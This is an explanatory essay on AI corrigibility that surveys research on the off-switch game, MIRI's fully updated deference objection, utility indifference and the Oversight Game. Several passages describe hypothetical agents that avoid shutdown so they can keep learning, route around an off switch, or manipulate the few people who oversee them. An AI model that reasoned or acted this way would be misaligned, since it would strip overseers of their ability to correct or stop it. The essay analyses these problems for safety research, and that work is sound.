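This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the owner tells the robot to shred every sheet that names a client and file the rest. If the robot's model doesn't record whether a sheet names a client, the orders will look inconsistent, and the robot will attribute some of them to carelessness and start overruling them. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features, such as the color of the paper, obeyed more than necessary but still learned what the person wanted. A designer who isn't sure which features matter should therefore err on the side of including extra ones.

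Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the robot obeys the first few orders (ten, in their simulations) and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, the robot keeps obeying. This helped robots whose models were missing features, but it doesn't catch every error. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish between a good action and a bad one. The person's choice looks the same to the robot every time, so it predicts perfectly and passes the test. Then it takes over and always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every future instruction to do so.

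Milli and colleagues recommend that designers aim for robots that can judge when to obey, but make them err on the side of obedience until the robots' models are better. This seems right for a household robot. If it obeys a foolish order to move the papers, the owner can move them back, but if it wrongly overrules an order to stop, it may do something nobody can undo.

### Fully updated deference

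In the example so far, the robot makes one decision, and its only further evidence is the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of evidence, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this into a general objection, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*.

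Suppose a powerful AI system considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be the right one, and believes that people know which is right. It starts to pursue U₁, sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that U₁ must be wrong. It now considers U₂ and U₃ equally likely. The system would score 100 points by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, and people working without it would score 70.

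| Option | Average value |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep pursuing U₁ | 0 |
| 2. Switch to U₂ | 50 |
| 3. Switch to U₃ | 50 |
| 4. Pursue an even mixture of U₂ and U₃ | 50 |
| 5. Shut down and leave the work to people | 70 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then pursue it | nearly 100 |

With only the first five options, the system shuts down, even though it is more capable than the people who take over. Adding more candidate goals usually strengthens the case for shutting down, because pursuing a mixture of many goals tends to serve each of them badly. But the sixth option is better than all the others, because the system can learn the right goal from the people who know it without letting them switch it off. It has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it knows the right goal, as long as it expects to learn it later.

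Arbital argues that a designer who tries to prevent this by making the answer impossible to learn also removes the system's reason to defer. If people's behavior gives no evidence about which function is right, the system has no reason to think that people would do better without the system, so it would act as if it were certain of its average objective, as in the average-reward result. The system also has the same reason to resist if the programmers want to replace the rule by which it learns its objective, because by its present rule the new one leads to the wrong answer.

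One reply is that nobody is harmed if the learning works. If the system ends up with the right objective, people get 100 points rather than 70, and shutting it down would have been a mistake. The objection to this reply is that reaching the right objective was the hard part. People wanted a switch in case the learning went wrong, and anyone who knew a rule that reliably led to the right objective could run it and would have much less need for a switch.

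Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the objection. Russell argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so unless the system is certain that observing is harmless, it should propose doing so and let people say no. He also thought that MIRI's example depended on an absurd prior, in which people definitely want the universe full of paperclips and the only question is which of three colors they should be. He added that if the system ended up only 0.1% away from the right objective, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

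Yudkowsky replied that a system stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to have settled by then on something disastrously far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky's argument works if the system could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and that people can no longer correct, and that Russell's works otherwise.

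In the table, the system expects to achieve 100 points and people only 70, whichever of the remaining functions is right. It therefore concludes that anyone who switches it off is making a mistake. The off-switch theorem assumed a person who doesn't make mistakes, so it doesn't apply here. The system can treat the switch as good advice only if it considers it possible that continuing to run would do harm.

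Suppose the system also assigns a 10% probability to its learning going wrong in a way it would never notice, with a result worth −300. Option 6 is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, so the system shuts down. Seeing somebody run for the switch should make it raise that 10% further. So uncertainty can support deference even in an agent that expects to learn a great deal, provided it is uncertain about its own learning as well as about the candidates on its list.

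Building that doubt into a real system is much harder than adding a line to a calculation. According to a 2017 Arbital article, an agent normally takes new evidence into account and then trusts the result. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after it has allowed for that belief, and that people will do better. The article offers no way to give an agent this belief. MIRI's objection therefore shows that a list of possible objectives isn't enough, though it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless. The objection also concerns an ideal reasoner, and it leaves open how soon a real system would find the sixth option or be able to carry it out.

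### Once the objective is settled

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that no longer doubts its objective or its competence. To this agent, people's power to overrule it is only a risk that it won't finish the job. Whatever its objective is, it gains from reducing that risk, unless the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. Clark notes that the conclusion reverses for an agent that is unsure of its objective, under the conditions of the off-switch game.

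An agent that cares about human welfare still has this incentive. It won't harm everybody to protect its plans, but it could manipulate the few people who oversee it. Suppose ten people oversee an agent that serves a million and values everyone's welfare equally. Even if manipulating the ten destroyed their welfare entirely, total welfare would fall by only 0.001%. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, the manipulation would be worthwhile if it improved the agent's results by more than that.

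But if the agent thinks its overseers might catch its mistakes, it loses something by corrupting those overseers, and the loss doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. Even an agent that knows exactly what people want may have misread a map or a medical record, and that is a good enough reason not to corrupt its overseers.

### Correction that doesn't depend on doubt

Other proposals try to make an agent accept correction without making it unsure of its objective. Wängberg and colleagues list three: make the agent indifferent to shutdown, prevent it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer to be off. An agent that prefers to be off will shut down as soon as it can do much harm, but it is also likely to shut down when people need it. Keeping an agent unaware that it can be shut down seems increasingly unrealistic for systems that learn from human writing.

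Carey tested several approaches on the robot with the sign error. The simplest is to hard-code the robot to obey the switch, so the person can ask for the safe action and press the switch if the robot heads for the risky one. A correct robot then earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. Without the hard-coding, the person always expected a loss. But this works only if the robot can't avoid the switch. When Carey added a route around the place where the switch works, the faulty robot took it.

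A large reward for shutting down stops the faulty robot from avoiding the switch, but it also leads a correct robot to shut down without doing any work. *Utility indifference* instead gives a robot that the person shuts down exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it should neither seek nor avoid the switch. In Carey's simple version, tiny differences in reward then decide what the robot does. It stays where the person can stop it if going around the switch slightly reduces its reward, but goes around if it can gain a little, say by using the switch's parts for something else.

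An agent with incomplete preferences might avoid this problem, because when it can't compare two options, a small bonus for one needn't make the agent prefer it. Clark observes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. The argument about settled objectives doesn't apply to such an agent, because that argument depends on the agent being able to rank every pair of outcomes.

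*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves the agent's original policy unchanged and adds a layer around it. At each step, the policy proposes an action. The added layer chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, while the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the person is overseeing. Both the layer and the person learn from experience when to choose each option. The agent therefore defers because asking at that point has led to higher reward in training, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers because of what it believes about U.

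Overman and Bayati's main theorem covers games in which any gain one side makes by changing its own policy raises a shared quantity by the same amount. If the agent does better by asking less, for example, the shared quantity rises equally. The person's payoff also has a part that depends on the agent's policy, so the theorem needs a further assumption, roughly that asking is a burden. If both conditions hold, the agent can't benefit from acting more independently in a way that harms the person. Overman and Bayati don't expect this to be true of AI systems in general. They treat the conditions as a specification that designers have to meet when they set the rewards and the burden of asking.

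In a small simulated world, the original policy went through lava added after its training. The simulated person knew nothing about the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask near the lava, where the person learned to oversee it, and to carry on elsewhere. It reached its goal without touching any lava. In a more realistic test, one language model played the agent and another played the person, each with 30 billion parameters, in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Training them together reduced safety violations, though the test doesn't show how a real person would behave.

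This approach doesn't require anybody to write down all the objectives a person might have, but somebody still has to recognize a violation to penalize it. Lava is easy to recognize, but at the desk, the designer would have to know that throwing away a tax record is a violation, which is part of the objective that nobody had stated. The person also can't intervene when the agent chooses to play. Overman and Bayati set this rule to study what makes an agent ask, but under it a badly trained layer could leave the person with no way to stop the system.

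Carey would prefer a separate shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is small enough for people to verify completely. Even if its reward function and prior were wrong, the system would need to have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Designers would have much less to get right than if they had to build a complete model of what a person wants. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe a system like this, but didn't describe one.
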